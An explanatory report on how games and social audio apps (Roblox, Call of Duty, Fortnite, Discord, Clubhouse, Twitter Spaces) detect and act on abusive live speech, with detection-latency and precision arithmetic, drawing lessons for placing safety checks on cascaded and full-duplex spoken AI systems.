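# Lessons from moderating live voice platforms for overseeing spoken AI systems

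## How live speech is monitored and how spoken AI works

Live voice moderation means detecting and acting on rule-breaking speech during a conversation or soon after it. Online games, consoles and social audio apps have worked on it for years. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children and teenagers, averaged 1.1 million hours of voice chat a day (Roblox, 2025). Spoken AI, meaning AI systems that converse with people by voice in real time, is newer but also widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including those who use dictation. In both settings, listeners hear words almost as soon as they are spoken, so there is very little time to intervene.

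### One sentence in a game lobby

*Hearing the Problem* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), a teaching case about the shooter game Call of Duty, describes a hypothetical voice lobby with four players. An adult recruiter for a white supremacist group is winning the trust of a 13-year-old. A third player, who is Hispanic, challenges the recruiter's conspiracy theories. The recruiter notices his accent, shouts a racial slur and tells him to "go back to where you came from". The fourth player listens and stays silent.

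Three people have heard that sentence by the time the speaker finishes it. All three count as exposed, because exposure means hearing harmful speech, whether or not the speaker aimed it at them. The target leaves the lobby at once.

Any further action depends on a person or a system noticing the violation. Proactive moderation looks for violations without waiting for a report, and Call of Duty does this with ToxMod, detection software from the Boston company Modulate. In the case study, ToxMod flags the conversation, temporarily restricts the recruiter's chat and sends a recording and a transcript to a human moderator, a step known as escalation. The moderator then decides on any lasting penalty. This is a favorable outcome in a scenario meant to show how the product works. Even so, the grounds for the high severity score are the age gap, the drift into ideology and the attempt to move the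 boy to a private server, and do not include the slur.

Reactive moderation depends on user reports, and a report seems unlikely in this lobby because the target has left, the boy feels flattered and the bystander has kept quiet. Slides from Modulate cite the Anti-Defamation League as finding that 8 percent of players ever report harassment. They also cite the game maker Riot, which could act on only 10.8 percent of the reports it received. Modulate sells an alternative to player reports and chose figures that support it, though the figures come from other organizations.

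A report also needs evidence, and speech leaves none unless someone records it. Epic Games' *Technical blog* (2023) explains that in Fortnite, each player's device holds roughly the last five minutes of everyone's speech in memory. Epic chose not to monitor voice chat and receives a copy only if a player files a report. Its systems then check the digital signatures that tie each 60-millisecond packet of sound to an account, and human moderators review the clip. A sanction may follow, and then an appeal. Closing the game erases the recording, so a target who quits Fortnite before filing a report loses the evidence.

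Roblox's text filters check messages within milliseconds and replace offending words with hash marks before other players see them. Since March 2026, the company has also rewritten some profanity. *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) gives the example of "Hurry tf up!", which might reach the team as "Hurry up!". Roblox acknowledges that voice "can't be blocked in the same way". Speakers get an on-screen warning afterwards and can lose access to voice chat for repeated violations.

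Checking speech before listeners hear it would disrupt the rhythm of conversation. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap in a clean handover between speakers at 200 to 600 milliseconds. A platform that held back each sentence until it was complete and had been checked would exceed that gap on nearly every turn.

### Where the delay comes from

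Detection latency is the time from a harmful utterance to its detection. The time to any resulting action is a separate measure and is often much longer.

The first part of the delay is waiting for enough speech to judge. Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, discarded training clips shorter than one second because they carried too little meaning. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* describes its 15-second window as a compromise between speed and context, and reports that three-quarters of utterances in Roblox's voice chat were shorter than that. A shorter window gives a faster result but includes less of the earlier speech.

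Transmission adds little delay, since voice travels in small packets many times a second. According to Modulate's *Voice Chat Moderation Is More Than Mere Transcription*, the company's first rough check runs on the player's own device and so needs no transmission. Computation is also quick. The fastest of three models that Roblox compared needed 50 milliseconds for each second of sound, or three-quarters of a second for a full window.

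The next part is human review, which takes minutes or more rather than seconds. A flagged clip waits until a moderator is free, and playing a five-minute Fortnite upload in full takes another five minutes. Roblox reports a median time to action of ten minutes for notices of illegal content of all kinds. The last part is the action itself. Software can display a warning immediately, but a suspension that depends on human judgement has to wait for a moderator's decision. A company that advertises "real-time" moderation may be describing only the first three of these five parts.

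### Transcribing speech or classifying sound

A platform can detect harm by transcribing speech and running a text classifier over the transcript, which lets it reuse the filters it already has for written chat. Transcription also adds delay and expense. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports that transcription with a small model takes 180 to 220 milliseconds and the text check takes another 50 to 100. Mike Pappas, Modulate's chief executive, told Olaizola Rosenblat that one hour of audio costs as much to process as millions of tokens (word fragments) of text.

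Transcription also loses information. Speech recognition typically gets 8 to 12 percent of words wrong in noisy conditions, according to *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, and the text classifier cannot identify which ones. Recognition quality also varies by language, according to the speech translation project *Seamless* (2023). Some abuse is conveyed through intonation or emotion, which a transcript leaves out. This matters a good deal in games, where friends trade insults for fun and the words alone may not distinguish banter from an attack.

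The other way is to train a classifier on the sound itself, as ToxMod and Roblox's system do. Such a classifier can pick up tone and volume, and it can be much smaller than a full transcription model. However, it detects some kinds of abuse much less accurately than others. In tests by Liu and colleagues at Roblox, a baseline audio classifier scored about 94 for profanity, 66 for racism, 37 for bullying and 35 for sexual or dating talk. These scores are average precision, which summarises a detector's accuracy across all its possible settings, with 100 as perfect. Unlike profanity, which consists of particular words, bullying depends on what a sentence means to the person who hears it. Rarity alone does not explain the gap, since the English test set held fewer hours of racist speech than of bullying.

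The two methods are not fully independent, because Roblox used its text filter to label the training data for its audio classifier. It split recordings at the silences, transcribed the pieces and ran the filter on the transcripts. A threat conveyed only by tone of voice would probably have been labelled harmless. Human-labelled speech can correct some of these errors, and Roblox has since added 29,000 hours of it, compared with 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech.

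Because closely analyzing every conversation is expensive, a platform may use triage, a cheaper first check that decides which speech to analyze further. The cues Pappas lists for ToxMod include shouting, crying, a player who goes unusually quiet, and a child drawn into one-on-one talk with an unconnected adult. If harmful speech triggers none of the cues that the first check looks for, it doesn't get the closer analysis.

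### What 100 clips show about a detector

Suppose that a detector checks 100 clips of speech and that ten of them really break the rules.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of all speech that breaks the rules, is 10 percent. Recall, the share of violations that the detector catches, is 60 percent (six of ten). Precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 86 percent (six of seven). The false positive rate, the share of harmless clips that it flags, is 1.1 percent (one of 90). Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports similar performance for a real detector, with 61 percent recall at a 1 percent false positive rate.

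Triage limits the system's recall because the closer analysis can only catch violations that the first check forwards. If the first check forwards eight of ten violations and the closer analysis recognises three-quarters of those, the system catches six.

The unrealistic number is probably the base rate. Roblox detected violations in as little as 0.01 percent of what users uploaded over most of 2024, though that figure lumps voice together with text and images and leaves out whatever the detectors missed. Take one clip in 1,000 instead and keep the same detector. Among 100,000 clips there are now 100 violations, of which it catches 60. It also flags 1,110 of the 99,900 harmless clips. Precision falls from 86 percent to about 5, so roughly 19 flags in 20 are wrong. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the relation is:

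$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

In Roblox's own tests, its classifier did very well on the kind of speech that users had reported, where violations are common. But the company expected more false positives when the classifier ran on all voice chat.

Operators choose the threshold for flagging speech, and a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more violations. Roblox started its voice warnings at cautious settings, which favor fewer false alarms. *Multi-Layer Guardrails for Voice Agents*, from the business software vendor Uniphore, recommends accepting more false alarms when software checks what a customer says to a spoken AI, because a false alarm there only leads to one unnecessary clarifying message. In a game, a false alarm can lead to a warning or a harsher penalty for a player who broke no rule.

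### Three designs of spoken AI and where to check them

A cascaded voice system turns speech into text, writes a text reply and converts that reply to sound. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models together in this way, and *DuplexCascade* (2026) reports that most deployed systems still work this way. The chain makes responses slow, and the language model never receives the speaker's intonation. *C3* (2025) links this loss to poor performance on ambiguous speech.

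The cascade is convenient for oversight because the whole conversation passes through text. An operator can add a guard model, a separate model that checks another model's input or output for harmful content. It can check the user's transcript before the system acts on it, a tool call (such as an instruction to a booking system) before it runs, and the written reply before it is spoken. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes generating speech only after the workflow reaches an approved answer. Transcription errors still carry over into the text checks, and these checks come too early to catch a fault in the synthetic voice.

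A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio directly. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which worked this way, answered faster than the cascade but still waited for silence before replying. The dependable checkpoints are the incoming and outgoing audio, and at each the operator must choose, as game companies do, between transcribing the audio and classifying it directly. Some models also produce text that can serve as a third checkpoint. Lu and colleagues describe how Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, generates a stream of text ahead of its speech. A guard model could read that text, but the text would not show the tone of the speech.

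A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, as people can on a telephone but not on a walkie-talkie. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) found that most speech models were still turn-based, meaning they waited for one turn to end before starting the next. In July 2026 OpenAI made the full-duplex GPT-Live the basis of ChatGPT Voice.

Without turns, there is no natural moment for a check after the user stops speaking and before the reply begins. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) instead describes checks on input and output that run during the conversation. When they find something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. GPT-Live also passes harder questions to a second model in the background, and that model's own safeguards apply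 to what it sends back.

These categories overlap because "full-duplex" describes the timing of a conversation, while "cascaded" and "speech-to-speech" describe how the system processes audio. *DuplexCascade* makes a cascade full-duplex by cutting the dialogue into very short chunks. Such a system keeps its text checkpoints, but a guard model that reads each chunk as it arrives can judge only a fragment of the dialogue.

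A game company that moderates voice chat can't review what players say before they say it, and it responds to violations by warning, muting or banning them. An AI operator can retrain the system it built and, in some designs, block a sentence before it is converted to audio. However, the user may be alone with the AI, with no bystander to report what was said. Anyone who oversees spoken AI therefore needs to work out how far the platforms' practices and failures apply under these conditions.

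## Discord's volunteer moderators and the missing record

Discord is a chat app, first popular with video game players, where any user can set up a community called a server. More than 90 million people use it every day, according to Discord (2026). Servers have text channels and voice channels, and unpaid members enforce the rules in both. Jiang, Kiene and colleagues (2019) interviewed 25 of these volunteers from 16 servers for *Moderation Challenges in Voice-based Online Communities on Discord*. At the time, Discord kept no recording of voice channels and the researchers knew of no software that could moderate speech there, so the volunteers had to listen for violations themselves.

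The researchers wrote to moderators of open servers and asked them to pass the invitation on. The interviews took place over Discord's voice chat and lasted between 42 and 97 minutes. Participants were aged 18 to 39. Eighteen were men, and 14 lived in the United States. Their servers ranged from a fan community of 150 members to a technical support server of almost 234,000, and most had more than a thousand.

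Interviews like these can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are, and participants who recruit their own colleagues may bring in people who think as they do. Jiang and colleagues justify their reliance on large servers by arguing that small groups need less formal moderation. A more serious gap is that every account of a ban comes from a moderator rather than the person banned. The sample also has no minors, although Discord lets users moderate from the age of 13, according to *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025).

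### Offences made of sound

All 16 servers prohibited spoken and written slurs. One of them punished a typed slur with a four-hour mute and a spoken one with an immediate ban. A voice channel usually holds 5 to 25 people, compared with hundreds in an active text channel. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a slur may feel more personal in the smaller group.

Other offences have no close equivalent in writing. One moderator said that on a typical day he muted at least one person for deliberate noise. Screaming drowns out everyone else in the channel, which typing in capitals doesn't do. Text channels have a "slow mode" that limits how often each person can post, but voice channels had nothing similar, so the screaming continued until a moderator stepped in.

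Some people played pornography through their microphones. One moderator was talking to friends over his loudspeakers when strangers joined and played it, and his brother heard it elsewhere in the house. Another group disrupted a game without saying anything. They kept joining the voice channel for five seconds and leaving for two minutes, and each time Discord played its notification sound to everyone present. The players couldn't turn the sound off or call a moderator without stopping the game.

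Music queues, where a bot plays songs from a shared playlist, depend on people taking turns. One member added about two hours of extremely loud music, which used up everyone else's turns. On another server, a member kept skipping songs other people had chosen.

The moderators also described raids, in which a group disrupts a channel together. In one, about 15 accounts with matching profile pictures played pornographic audio at once. Some raids involved thousands of automated accounts. Moderators could act against only one account at a time, so the others could leave before moderators reached them.

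Software that measured volume would catch the screaming, but it would also flag people with badly adjusted microphones. One moderator told such people how loud they were before taking any action. He judged intent partly by how a person arrived. Troublemakers tended to make noise immediately, while other people usually began with a greeting. This only works if a moderator is there when the person joins, and volunteers can't sit in every channel all day. The software would also miss the repeated notification sounds and the skipped songs, which aren't especially loud.

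### From a complaint to a decision

Most of this work was reactive. When a member complained, an available moderator joined the voice channel to listen. This could work only if the offence was still going on, so moderators could not catch a slur that took a second to say.

A moderator who arrived in time still had to identify the speaker. Discord puts a green circle around the profile picture of anyone who is talking, but one moderator said it was hard to tell who was speaking when everyone talked at once during a fight. When a member leaves the channel, their picture disappears, and moderators lose the link between the voice and an account. Some members left as soon as they saw others getting banned.

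Offenders could also behave while a moderator was listening. When one moderator joined a channel where six users were harassing a female player, they went quiet at once. He left, asked an ordinary member to join, and recorded the conversation through that member. (*Harassment in Social Virtual Reality* (Blackwell, Ellison and colleagues, 2019) found that people whose voices revealed their gender or dialect were more likely to be harassed.) Three of the 25 moderators had sent trusted members or undercover colleagues into voice channels. This got them evidence, but people in a channel no longer knew who was listening. Jiang and colleagues worry that this could discourage members from speaking at all, though they did not interview members about it.

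If the offence was over, moderators listed who had been in the channel, messaged each person and compared the answers. One moderator wanted at least two other people to confirm an accusation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Discord moderators and seven users for *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* and found moderators still doing this several years later. In one case, a member streamed gory footage in a voice chat and stopped before a moderator arrived or anyone could record it, so the moderators had to ask bystanders what had happened. A log of when members joined and left can help establish a timeline, but community moderators don't have that log for private channels, where they depend on the person complaining to name the witnesses.

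Asking for two witnesses gives some protection against one person with a grudge, but none against a group that has agreed on a story. A member accused by such a group has no recording to use in their defense.

Some moderators accepted recordings from members. One server accepted only screen recordings, because sound alone did not show which account was speaking. On another server, a member objected to being recorded, which he believed was illegal under Turkish law. According to Jiang and colleagues, eleven American states and several countries require everyone in a conversation to consent to being recorded. Neither Discord nor any of the 16 servers had a procedure for obtaining that consent, so volunteers could break the law while enforcing a server's rules.

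### Warnings, bans and missing appeals

With evidence this weak, 23 of the 25 moderators preferred to start with a warning. One described joining a channel, chatting until he understood what was happening, and then warning people aloud if they were breaking a rule. A mistaken warning does an innocent member little harm, and everyone else in the channel hears the rule.

Moderators were not always this careful. One team banned a member after a single complaint that he had been shouting racist abuse. "We kind of took it at face value," a moderator said. Another moderator banned newcomers without a warning if they began with sexist or derogatory remarks, because he thought first impressions were especially important in voice chat. Others treated similar names or profile pictures as proof of a raid and punished the accounts without listening to them, although members of some servers adopt matching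 names as a joke.

The written rules did little to limit these decisions. Only two servers had guidelines for behavior in voice channels, and both also had a catch-all rule that gave moderators the final say. One moderator said that covering everything would take "a million different rules". Another called the catch-all "a nice get-out clause for the moderator". Under such a rule, a banned member cannot argue that the ban broke the rules.

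The team that had acted on a single complaint considered its ban fair because the member never appealed. Moderators who had banned suspected raiders without checking gave the same reason. This reasoning works only if people usually appeal when a ban is wrong, and they might not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some leave in frustration. Wang and colleagues found that moderators often tell users which rule they broke without saying which message broke it, so users have to contact the moderators to learn what they are appealing against. The effort involved can also deter people. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system meant to reduce moderators' workload by asking banned Reddit users for more information before moderators consider their appeals. A user who appeals a ban for something said aloud can offer little more than a denial.

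The absence of an appeal is weak evidence that a ban was fair. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 bans are mistaken, and that 30 percent of wrongly banned users appeal, compared with 10 percent of the others. Then 14 mistaken bans and 72 correct ones go unchallenged, so about 16 percent of unchallenged bans are mistaken, compared with 20 percent of all bans. If both groups appealed at the same rate, the absence of an appeal would be no evidence at all.

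Some platforms publish how many moderation decisions they change on appeal. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* covers appeals by users of its blogging site Tumblr in the European Union in the second half of 2025. Excluding duplicates, the company approved 3,488 appeals and rejected 3,935, so it reversed or altered nearly half of the decisions it reconsidered. Tumblr is not a voice platform, and users with good cases may be more likely to appeal, so Discord's error rate could be quite different. But Automattic would probably have left most of those 3,488 decisions in place if nobody had appealed.

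### Moderators in virtual reality

Moderators can't say much in interviews about offences they never noticed. For *Challenges of Moderating Social Virtual Reality*, Sabri, Chen and colleagues (2023) attended 100 scheduled public events on AltspaceVR, Horizon Worlds and Rec Room, three platforms where people talk and move around as avatars. They saw potentially harmful behavior at 45 of the events. There was no moderator at 22 of those 45. At 14 a moderator dealt with the problem, and at the other nine a moderator was present but took no action.

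The researchers counted 65 separate incidents, many of which involved movement or objects instead of speech, and moderators responded to 15. They dealt with six of 17 cases of disruptive noise but only one of ten cases of harmful or harassing language. The sample favored busy events, and the researchers decided what counted as harmful, so the 45 percent does not apply to virtual reality in general. A moderator may also have seen an incident and judged it harmless, but one response to ten cases of abusive language is still a low rate.

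One reason is that sound carries only a short distance in most of these virtual worlds. The researchers also interviewed 11 volunteer moderators, all active on AltspaceVR. One said she watched for the speech bubble that appears when a distant avatar talks, then moved closer or asked somebody nearby what was going on. Offenders who know where the moderators are can wait for them to move away.

Moderators in virtual reality also removed people without evidence. In Rec Room, a moderator removed a user whom someone else had accused of being transphobic, without asking what the user had said. At a talent show, moderators threw out performers whose acts they disliked.

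Horizon Worlds and Rec Room also let users vote to remove someone, which can work when no moderator is there. But voters may not have seen or heard the incident. At one event, an avatar kissed another without consent, and a bystander explained to the target how to turn on the safety settings. Somebody then started a vote to remove the bystander. Chen, Wu and Jacucci (2025), in *Democratic Moderation*, report that users like the immediacy of such votes but that consensus is hard to reach.

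Other users rely on their friends. In *Teen Vigilance* (2026), a teenager describes joining Discord voice channels with friends to look out for one another. They used Discord's soundboard, which plays short sound effects, as a covert signal when someone seemed about to give away personal information. Many of the teenagers in the study preferred this kind of arrangement, which can prevent harm before there is anything to report.

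### What a recording would settle

Jiang and colleagues propose that Discord build recording into its moderation tools, show which account is speaking at each moment, and ask users for consent when they first join a voice channel. The recordings would show who said what and when, so a moderator could review a complaint the next day and a falsely accused member would have evidence for an appeal. Moderators would have less need for witnesses or undercover accounts.

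It would also mean recording many people who had done nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping only a short stretch of recent audio, such as the last 30 seconds, with each speaker labelled. The system would delete older audio unless someone had filed a report. Fortnite's five-minute recording works in much the same way. A 30-second clip protects privacy better, but a shaken listener could easily take longer than that to decide to report, and the clip might leave out whatever started the argument. Wang and colleagues did not build or test the system, and they note that Discord had already begun encrypting calls so that even the company can't listen.

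Recordings also make review faster. Voice messages, unlike calls, are already recorded. When a user reports one, Discord transcribes it. Reviewers read the transcript first and then listen to the audio for context, according to Discord's *How We Put Safety at the Center of Everything We Build*.

To manage noise, Jiang and colleagues suggest that software could temporarily mute a very loud account and ask the user to check the microphone. It could also alert moderators to unusually long tracks in a music queue and leave the decision to them. They are more cautious about automatic detection of slurs, partly because speech recognition may treat people with unfamiliar accents unfairly and partly because the moderators disagreed. One banned every variant of a particular racial slur. Another said that his server's rules also made no distinction. But he saw a clear difference between using the word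 to greet a friend and using it to say that Black people should leave the country, so he and the first moderator could disagree about the same recording.

Moderators who witness an incident face similar doubts. In LiveWire's *What Being a Metaverse Bouncer Taught Me About the Potential Future*, a volunteer describes a man's avatar bouncing repeatedly into a woman's face. In virtual reality, this can be a greeting or sexual harassment. The moderators saw it happen but didn't know whether the two people were friends. One eventually told the man to stop. AI moderation might not do better. *Safety vs. Social Image* (2026) cites interviews with 39 users of social virtual reality, who thought it would be consistent but would often misread context.

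A recording can't make a moderator impartial either. One woman told Wang and colleagues that if a moderator knew her gender, he would dismiss her report as oversensitive. A recording also doesn't let moderators remove only the offending words. They can delete a text message without acting against its author, but in a voice channel they can prevent further abuse only by muting or removing the speaker.

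## Clubhouse and Twitter Spaces: live rooms and temporary recordings

Unlike Discord, the phone app Clubhouse recorded its users' live group conversations. It usually deleted each recording as soon as the conversation ended. The app started with a small group of testers in March 2020 and admitted newcomers only by invitation until July 2021. Culliford (2021), in *From Clubhouse to Twitter Spaces, social media grapples with live audio moderation*, reported for Reuters that it had 10 million weekly users by February 2021. Clubhouse had nine full-time employees that January, according to its *Transparency Report 2021*. That was about one employee, in any role, for every million weekly users, although outside contractors helped with moderation.

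Larger companies soon copied the format. *Harmonizing the Cacophony with MIC* (Bajpai, Asher and colleagues, 2021) lists Twitter, Facebook, Reddit, Telegram, Slack and Discord among those that added live audio rooms. Twitter also discussed buying Clubhouse for about $4 billion, according to *Twitter held discussions for $4 billion acquisition of Clubhouse* (Roof, Wagner and Deveau, 2021). Those talks ended, and Twitter went ahead with its own version, Spaces.

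Both companies had rules against abuse and hate speech, but they relied heavily on users to enforce them. First Draft's *An introduction to live audio social media and misinformation* attributes some of the early interest in Clubhouse to its relaxed attitude to moderation. Clubhouse required real names, yet Fortune (2021) describes a speaker who called himself Brad Pitt and admitted only at the end of the conversation that he was somebody else. Twitter tested Spaces with 1,000 users in February 2021. It told Culliford it was considering running transcripts through the tools it used to find problem tweets. It excluded people who had recently broken its rules from the trial until it had settled on a moderation plan.

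### What a host controls

The person who opens a Clubhouse room is its host, which the app calls a "moderator". Under Clubhouse's *Community Guidelines* (2021), the host chose who could speak. Almost everyone else joined the audience muted and had to press a button to ask for a turn. The host could decline the request, mute a speaker, send a speaker back to the audience, permanently remove someone from the room, or end the room at any time.

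This arrangement would have prevented much of the noise that Discord's volunteers dealt with. No one would have heard a newcomer who started screaming on Clubhouse, and hundreds of accounts could raid a room and fill the audience without making a sound. However, a host who lets someone speak can't know what that person will say. Abuse could also reach many more people than on Discord. Clubhouse rooms held up to 8,000 people in early 2021, so thousands could hear a slur before the host muted the speaker.

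Spaces works in much the same way. On X, formerly Twitter, up to 13 people can speak at once, including the host and two co-hosts. The host can mute, remove, block or report any of them.

### A report at 8:42 and a report at 10:00

Under its January 2021 guidelines, Clubhouse recorded each live room solely to investigate reports. The recording was encrypted and left out the audience and any muted speaker. If someone reported a violation while the room was open, Clubhouse kept the audio until it finished investigating. If nobody did, it deleted the audio when the room ended. Users could still report an incident later from their profile page, but Clubhouse warned them that it would not have the audio.

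Suppose a Clubhouse room opens at 8:00 in the evening and closes at 9:00. At 8:40 one speaker directs a racial slur at another. At 8:42 a listener taps that speaker's picture and files a report, so Clubhouse keeps the recording. A reviewer can then listen to it to check whether the listener heard correctly, who spoke and what led up to the remark.

Now suppose that nobody reports the slur during the room, and a listener who needed time to calm down reports it at 10:00, an hour after Clubhouse deleted the recording. Clubhouse promised to investigate every report, but its reviewer has little more than one person's word against another's, like a Discord moderator who arrives too late. Clubhouse explains in *How to Report a Trust & Safety Violation* that when users don't report in the app, it may lack the audio and "cannot always verify the report".

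On Clubhouse, a report saved the recording only if it was made before the room closed, and the host decided when to close it. Conversations often went on for hours. If this one had lasted until midnight, a report from inside the room at 10:00 would have saved the recording, but if the host had closed the room at 8:41, a report at 8:42 would have been too late. Fortnite, by contrast, keeps the evidence on players' own devices, and some consoles let a player attach a clip to a report.

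Clubhouse may later have allowed a little more time. Its 2021 transparency report refers to reports made while a room is live "or shortly thereafter". Its privacy policy from three years after the original guidelines promises deletion "shortly after the Room ends" (Clubhouse, 2024). Neither document gives a number of minutes.

Deleting the audio quickly protected privacy, because Clubhouse couldn't hand over a recording it no longer had. Elliott (2021), in *Jordan's government used secretly recorded Clubhouse audio to spread disinformation*, reports that people in Saudi Arabia and Hong Kong used the app to discuss taboo political subjects and worried that the authorities were listening. But deletion didn't stop listeners from making their own recordings, as somebody did in the Jordanian case. Clubhouse prohibited recording without permission, so even a listener who wanted proof of abuse had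 to break the rules to get it.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) objected that Clubhouse's approach required targets and witnesses to respond as the abuse happened. Twitter gave people more time. It told Culliford that it kept Spaces audio for 30 days, or longer if there was an incident, and by December 2021 it was keeping audio for up to 90 days. On Spaces, the listener who complained at 10:00 would have had a recording to support the complaint.

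A suspended user might also need the recording to appeal. Clubhouse promised to delete the audio when it completed an investigation and made no exception for appeals, so it may not have been able to listen again. In 2021 users submitted 8,229 appeals, and Clubhouse overturned 1,632 suspensions, or 20 percent. Clubhouse's *Transparency Report 2022* gives a rate of 7 percent for 2022. The drop could mean that the original decisions improved, but the number of appeals also more than tripled, and the 2022 total included duplicates.

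### Large audiences and no one listening

On Yom Kippur in September 2020, people in a 300-person Clubhouse room made false claims about the Holocaust and argued that Jews controlled the banks. The Forward's *Is Clubhouse equipped to handle hate speech and antisemitism?* recounts the episode, which Yair Rosenberg had reported for Tablet Magazine. In a post that autumn, Clubhouse acknowledged "a number of serious incident reports" after a week of intense conversations about race and religion. It condemned antisemitism and anti-Black racism, promised faster investigations and announced training and badges for hosts. Because it did not discuss individual cases, outsiders could not tell whether staff had listened to a recording of the Yom Kippur room.

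Similar rooms appeared in spring 2021 and attracted hundreds of listeners. A Twitter user who said he had listened reported hearing claims that Jews controlled the Federal Reserve and had been behind the slave trade. Clubhouse said it had "shut down a number of rooms". Its staff could evidently close a room without the host's agreement, but they closed these only after a large audience had gathered.

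In November 2021, 400 people attended a Twitter Space whose title said that Black people deserved nothing. Dwoskin, Oremus and colleagues (2021), in *Twitter Spaces is being used by the Taliban and white nationalists*, investigated this and other Spaces for The Washington Post. Twitter acknowledged that it had neither human moderators nor software monitoring the audio live. It did scan titles for slurs, but the scan probably missed the one in this title because it was misspelled. Twitter's software also promoted some of the offensive Spaces to more users because they were already popular. The company blamed a bug, which it said it had dealt with. It later said that a separate team reviewed audio after users reported it, and that it was developing tools to enforce its rules proactively.

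Twitter's longer storage period would have helped someone who complained the next day, but it could not reduce exposure during the broadcast because nobody at Twitter was listening.

### Warnings before Spaces opened

Twitter opened Spaces in May 2021 to accounts with more than 600 followers. Shortly before that, Kayvon Beykpour, a senior executive, told colleagues that people were likely to break the rules in audio chats, according to someone who attended his presentation. Employees had already asked whether Spaces would have software to scan speech for violations. They were told that the technology did not exist and that Twitter's few human moderators could not listen to tens of thousands of conversations in many languages.

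Three employees told The Washington Post that when people suggested slowing down, managers dismissed them or excluded them from meetings. One remembered at least five meetings where someone raised the lack of moderation. Meanwhile, Twitter had expanded the Spaces team from about a dozen people in 2020 to more than 100. When the audience fell from over 1.5 million in May to under a million in July, the manager in charge told the team to increase it fivefold by the end of the year.

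These accounts come from current and former employees who spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances. Twitter declined to comment on its internal dynamics. But it confirmed on the record that it had no live moderation, and its statements to Culliford in February show that it was considering automatic detection before the launch.

Even if no software could judge the speech reliably, Twitter could have sent its few reviewers to the largest rooms first. It already counted listeners to decide which rooms to promote. Suppose 1,000 rooms are open, 20 with 400 listeners each and the other 980 with five each. The 20 large rooms contain 8,000 of the 12,900 listeners, so reviewers who checked 2 percent of the rooms would cover 62 percent of the audience. Reviewers would have missed a recruiter talking to four people, and they might have arrived after the worst had been said, but they could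 have ended a Space that openly advertised racism to 400 listeners.

### When the host causes the harm

Giving hosts control works well when they object to the harm. A host who hears a slur can mute the speaker within seconds, much faster than a company could review a report. It is hard to know how often hosts did this, because the company might never hear about a problem they resolved themselves.

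Clubhouse also argued that live conversation lets people correct each other. In its example, someone makes a false medical claim and a physician in the room challenges it. But the physician can speak only if the host allows it, and a host who agrees with the false claim can leave the physician in the audience.

In many of the Spaces that Dwoskin and colleagues described, the hosts supported what was being said. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, its supporters hosted dozens of conversations in English and Pashto. Emerson Brooking, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, heard open antisemitism in some of them and noticed that Twitter enforced its rules against pro-Taliban tweets while ignoring the audio. One user posted screenshots of eight pro-Taliban Spaces to get the company's attention. He said Twitter did not immediately remove many of the accounts he had flagged,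 and the same people opened new Spaces every day.

Reports are less likely in such rooms because the audience may agree with the host. Clubhouse did close rooms, but it had to find out about them first. Shireen Mitchell, who tracks online harassment, overstated the problem when she told The Forward that administrators could do "absolutely nothing" to intervene successfully under Clubhouse's guidelines.

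The host's other powers made abuse even harder to discover. Clubhouse users could not see or join a room if a host or speaker there had blocked them. This protected people from harassers, but it also let a host exclude the people he was talking about, who had the most reason to complain. A host who had said something indefensible could also end the room before anyone reported it, and Clubhouse would then delete the recording.

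A platform that gives hosts this much control needs a way to find bad hosts without depending on the hosts or their audiences. Twitter did this crudely by keeping recent rule-breakers out of its trial. In 2022, Clubhouse searched for keywords in profiles, clubs and other spaces where users gathered. It reviewed 14,400 of these and took action on 38 percent. That is a high rate for a search of this kind, but it doesn't show how many violations the search missed, which could include those spoken aloud by hosts with innocuous profiles.

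### What became of the apps

Clubhouse lost much of its audience when lockdowns eased. In April 2023 it announced that it was cutting more than half its staff (Fortune, 2023). It still outlasted the live audio products of Reddit, Meta and Spotify, according to The Hustle's *Clubhouse outlasted its copycats*.

In the second half of 2022, Clubhouse gave users more responsibility for moderation by introducing Houses, smaller communities whose founders could review complaints and remove members. Company staff continued to handle the most serious violations. Yurieff reports in *Clubhouse Is Now an Audio Messaging App* that the company then turned to group chats of recorded voice messages. These remain available until someone deletes them, so a listener can usually report one the next day and expect a reviewer to hear it.

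Clubhouse also kept live rooms, and its 2024 privacy policy still provides for temporary recordings. The policy also allows the company to review audio proactively and make temporary transcripts for safety checks, but does not specify how often it does so. In its August 2025 guidelines, Clubhouse still asks users to report violations (Clubhouse, 2025).

Spaces continued after Elon Musk took over Twitter, and the company reinstated some of the hosts it had banned. Media Matters' *Right-wing accounts recently reinstated by Twitter CEO Elon Musk are unleashing misinformation* reports that the white nationalist Nick Fuentes hosted a Space during a 24-hour return to the site. Media Matters campaigns against right-wing misinformation, but its example shows that a host's record can be a useful warning before anyone speaks.

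According to X's *How to host a Space*, the company keeps copies of all Spaces for a limited time to check for spam and abuse, and can end a Space that breaks its rules. Spaces now have automatic captions, which appear within a few seconds. X could run the captions through a text filter, much as Twitter proposed in February 2021, but it describes them only as an option for listeners.

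## Keeping recordings: console clips, encrypted calls and Alexa

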